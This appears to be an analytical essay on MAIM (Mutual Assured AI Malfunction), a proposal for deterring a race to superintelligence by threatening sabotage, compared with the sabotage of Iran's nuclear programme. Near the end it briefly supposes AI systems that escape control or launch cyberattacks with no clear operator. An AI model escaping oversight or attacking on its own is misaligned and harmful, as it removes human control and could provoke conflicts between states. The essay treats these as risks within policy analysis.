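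In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the attacker, and he multiplies three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. But by his definitions the delay requires only the first two steps, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

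Attacks delayed parts of Iran's nuclear program by several months to two years, but the government did not give in. Even after the bombing of 2025 and 2026, when it says it had stopped enriching uranium, it refused to give up the right to do so.

### Would a rival see the project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and computing power, Arnold wrote, but progress may depend just as much on better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 when it released R1, a model it had developed far more cheaply than leading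 American ones.

Arnold also thought a breakthrough might happen faster than analysts could interpret the evidence for it, and that a dozen or more American laboratories, some with several sites, would be hard to follow. Watching them closely could raise tensions, because spying that reveals a rival's progress can also be used to steal its technology. A state that feared sabotage would have reason to hide its progress or lie about it.

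A state could overestimate or underestimate the threat from a rival's AI program. Arnold imagined American analysts mistaking a Chinese purchase of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the government only wanted a national cloud service. They might also miss a new model design that put China far ahead. If each side feared that the other was about to attack, each would have a reason to attack first.

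Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. The MIRI essay objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs inspections to detect. A state could demand inspections by threatening other targets, but that would be a form of blackmail with no clear precedent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that poor visibility would be a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that most projections allow months or years for an intelligence recursion to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but if states decide in advance to act on what they see, each mistake becomes more dangerous.

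The attackers of Natanz had better public information than any state is likely to have about a rival's AI. IAEA inspectors published counts of Iran's cascades every quarter, and in June 2025 the agency could give the stock of 60% enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Anyone who knew the formula for separative work could use these figures to estimate how long Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb. Inspection had limits, though, and Iran began building its Fordow plant in secret. Outsiders can estimate how many accelerators a large site holds, but no formula converts that number into the time left until superintelligence.

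The Iranian record mostly contradicts the claim that threats lead to transparency. Iran gave inspectors the most access under the 2015 deal, in return for sanctions relief. The standing threat of air strikes may have helped bring Iran to that agreement, which would count in MAIM's favour. But Iran cut the inspectors' access after the sabotage at Karaj and again after the bombing.

One of the two countries may also be able to see more of the other's AI work. Arnold noted that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models openly, but he thought their laboratories were harder to infiltrate than American ones, whose security was "shockingly lax". China might therefore see an American project fairly clearly. Delaney agreed that the United States probably couldn't stop China from following its technical progress, but he thought it was much harder to predict what the technology would do. He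 added that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China could have good information and still fail to act on it.

### Would sabotage cause enough delay?

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that an owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training runs elsewhere. The MIRI essay adds that a developer can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model if a training run goes wrong. Its author took part in war games about the AI race in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both sides slowed down without stopping.

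According to the MIRI essay, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. That fits the inspectors' counts, but it is weak evidence of the most damage sabotage can do, because Stuxnet's developers seem to have held back on purpose. The blackout of April 2021 disabled more centrifuges, though Iran had repaired most of the damage within five months.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, raise a more basic objection in their 2025 commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state which stops its AI project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, the threatened state may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

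A simple calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a state from trying to reach superintelligence first. Let V be the value the state places on getting there first, c the cost of trying, and p the chance that sabotage makes the attempt fail. On average, trying is worth (1 − p)V − c and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat deters the state only if p > 1 − c/V. If V is ten times c, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time. Stopping may also let a rival win, which would push the required p higher still, but a very cautious government might give up at a lower p.

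The attacker can lower this requirement by threatening more than the project. If successful sabotage also comes with a punishment that inflicts a loss of D on the target, the condition becomes p > (V − c)/(V + D). With D as large as V, sabotage would need to succeed only 45% of the time. The MIRI essay similarly concludes that, since sabotage alone probably can't guarantee failure, MAIM would have to rely on attacking targets beyond the AI project, which makes a wider war more likely.

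In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The threat could steer the state towards less dangerous methods than an intelligence recursion, and the state would have to spend money and time on protecting its clusters instead of on research. They also thought that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This last point is stronger if chips are already scarce, since blocking the supply would make even a modest loss last.

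Iran's experience supports part of this reply. Protecting its program was a burden for Iran, which needed more than two years to replace one assembly building with a workshop in a mountain. But the threat did not steer Iran towards safer methods. The attackers had to strike repeatedly, and Iran's enrichment capacity still grew at least eightfold between 2020 and 2025. Sabotage never came close to ending the program, and only open bombing put all of the centrifuges out of action.

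Natanz is a poor guide to the value of a short delay, however, because Israel and the United States were trying to keep Iran from ever having a bomb, not racing to build one first. A few months therefore gained them little. In an AI race, a few months could decide who leads. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Stuxnet probably set Iran back three to seven months, and a similar delay to an American project might let China catch up. The United States could then sabotage China's project in turn, which would slow both countries and leave neither ahead.

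A state that is behind in AI may also find it easier to steal a model than to sabotage a cluster. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which would help it keep up without destroying anything. Iran's enemies had no equivalent option, because copying its enrichment program would not have protected them. Delaney noted in his later review that theft would help China less if it had too few chips to run the model at the same scale.

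### What would count as crossing the line?

Hendrycks has proposed a red line for MAIM, under which states should not tolerate a rival's fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. The MIRI essay argues that a state that waited for this would have almost no time to respond. An earlier line creates other difficulties. It would catch useful products too, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools.

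Wildeford and Delaney expected a state to exploit this vagueness by advancing in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubted that there would be any decisive moment. He expected superintelligence to come gradually and to reach some fields long before others. Scientific discoveries also need testing and factories need building, so a lead in AI might take years to become a military advantage. If he is right, states have less reason for the sabotage that MAIM predicts.

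Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by taking down the American power grid. Delaney notes that there is no clear rule for when a NATO country would shoot down intruding Russian aircraft, but that they would probably intrude more often if they faced no risk. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that if talks failed, minor sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed a line.

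Enrichment is easy to measure, so a red line should have been easier to draw for Iran than for an AI developer. Yet the attacks did not come at any one level of enrichment. Iran was enriching to less than 5% when Stuxnet broke its centrifuges and when the assembly centre exploded in 2020. It had reached 20% by the blackout of April 2021 and 60% by the bombing of June 2025. The attackers had to consider diplomacy and opportunity too. Iran also advanced gradually, and no one openly attacked its plants for more than four years after it reached 60%.

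The sabotage also did not make very clear what Iran had to stop doing. Stuxnet could not warn Iran while Iran blamed its centrifuge failures on ordinary breakage. The blackout was obviously an attack, but Iran responded by enriching to 60% within a week, which the attackers are very unlikely to have wanted. Covert sabotage is a poor way to set limits for a rival, because the attacker usually wants to avoid admitting responsibility.

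Iran's enrichment record does fit the case for ambiguity. As far as inspectors could tell, Iran never enriched uranium beyond 60%, although it could quickly have reached weapons grade. Fear of an open attack may have held it back. Its leaders may equally have found that being close to a bomb helped them more in negotiations than having one would.

### Would sabotage lead to war?

China might hesitate to sabotage an American AI project for fear of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the 2018 American nuclear strategy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might rather risk the United States using superintelligence to dominate them than risk nuclear war. The United States might also think their threats were a bluff.

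Mazarr thought neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja described frontier data centres as easy targets because they are large, hot and hard to put underground. They may have different attacks in mind. Disabling a whole country's AI industry would require a very large attack, but a single developer may have two fifths of its computing power in one place.

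In an earlier essay that Mazarr quotes, he and his RAND colleagues also warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's progress so anxiously that misunderstandings would be likely. Mazarr argued that the superpowers avoided nuclear war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the critics were blaming MAIM for the dangers of superintelligence itself. They argued that without agreed rules, a frightened state might attack anyway, and one with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it saw no way to steal or disrupt its rivals' models. They considered a bid for total dominance the real aggression and sabotage a form of self-defence. They admitted that states do not see it that way now, but said that people in 1930 would have found MAD absurd.

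The Iranian case provides almost no evidence on this dispute because Iran could not threaten the United States or Israel with anything comparable. It had no nuclear weapons, and the United States or Israel could bomb it with far less risk than they would run by bombing China. Iran seems to have held back after the sabotage mainly because it was weak and wanted a deal. An equal power would have less reason to hold back. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, the editors expected the race between the United States and China to intensify along with their wider rivalry.

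Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, because the project's owner still risks losing the project. That is true for the owner, but a government deciding whether to retaliate cares who attacked it. Physical attacks on Iran became public almost at once, and officials named Israel within days. If China bombed an American cluster, secrecy would probably not last long enough to prevent a crisis.

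A state can do heavy damage in open war even if its enemies are stronger. In 2026 Iran controlled the Strait of Hormuz and hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Wildeford and Delaney had written in 2025 that states regarded missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale". Iran's drone strikes weakened that norm, but they don't confirm the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Iran attacked during a war that had already begun, and it did not give fear of superintelligence as a reason.

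### Would states leave their clusters exposed?

MAIM works better if each side's AI projects stay vulnerable. According to Delaney, governments that prefer MAIM to an unrestrained race would therefore put data centres in remote places and not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch their projects and disable them without using missiles.

RAND researchers recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its own so that nobody could gain from breaking the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose deterring conflict by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. They aren't trying to win the race or slow it down. But if China hid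 its clusters too, the United States would find it harder to get the detailed intelligence on Chinese AI that Mazarr also wants.

Iran put its most important halls and workshops underground, as one would expect from the RAND proposals, and the Emirati government has considered burying part of its planned AI campus. Governments that fear an attack tend to protect what they value, so MAIM's least realistic condition may be that they leave their most important computers exposed.

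If a rival heavily hardened its AI clusters and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation that it had hostile intentions. Iran's example shows why that inference is risky. Its tunnels protected a program that alarmed its neighbours, but it also had good reason to expect bombs. The tunnels did not save its centrifuges in 2025, though they probably saved much of its enriched uranium. A large AI cluster would be harder to bury than centrifuges because accelerators need far more power and cooling.

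### What changed in 2026

AI models became much better at cyberattacks in 2026, according to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Stuxnet took years of planning and detailed knowledge of one plant. If AI systems could do more of this work, more states could carry out covert sabotage, although defenders could use the same systems to find their own weaknesses first. Attackers could also become harder to identify. Wildeford and Delaney warned that advanced AI might imitate another country's programming style, or attack without any clear operator behind it.

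In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. It might let one government tell the other that a break-in was an accident, or the work of an AI system that had escaped control, before the victim treated it as sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on continuing talks of this kind to clarify vague red lines. But talks do not guarantee restraint. American and Iranian negotiators had met two days before the bombing of Iran resumed in February 2026.
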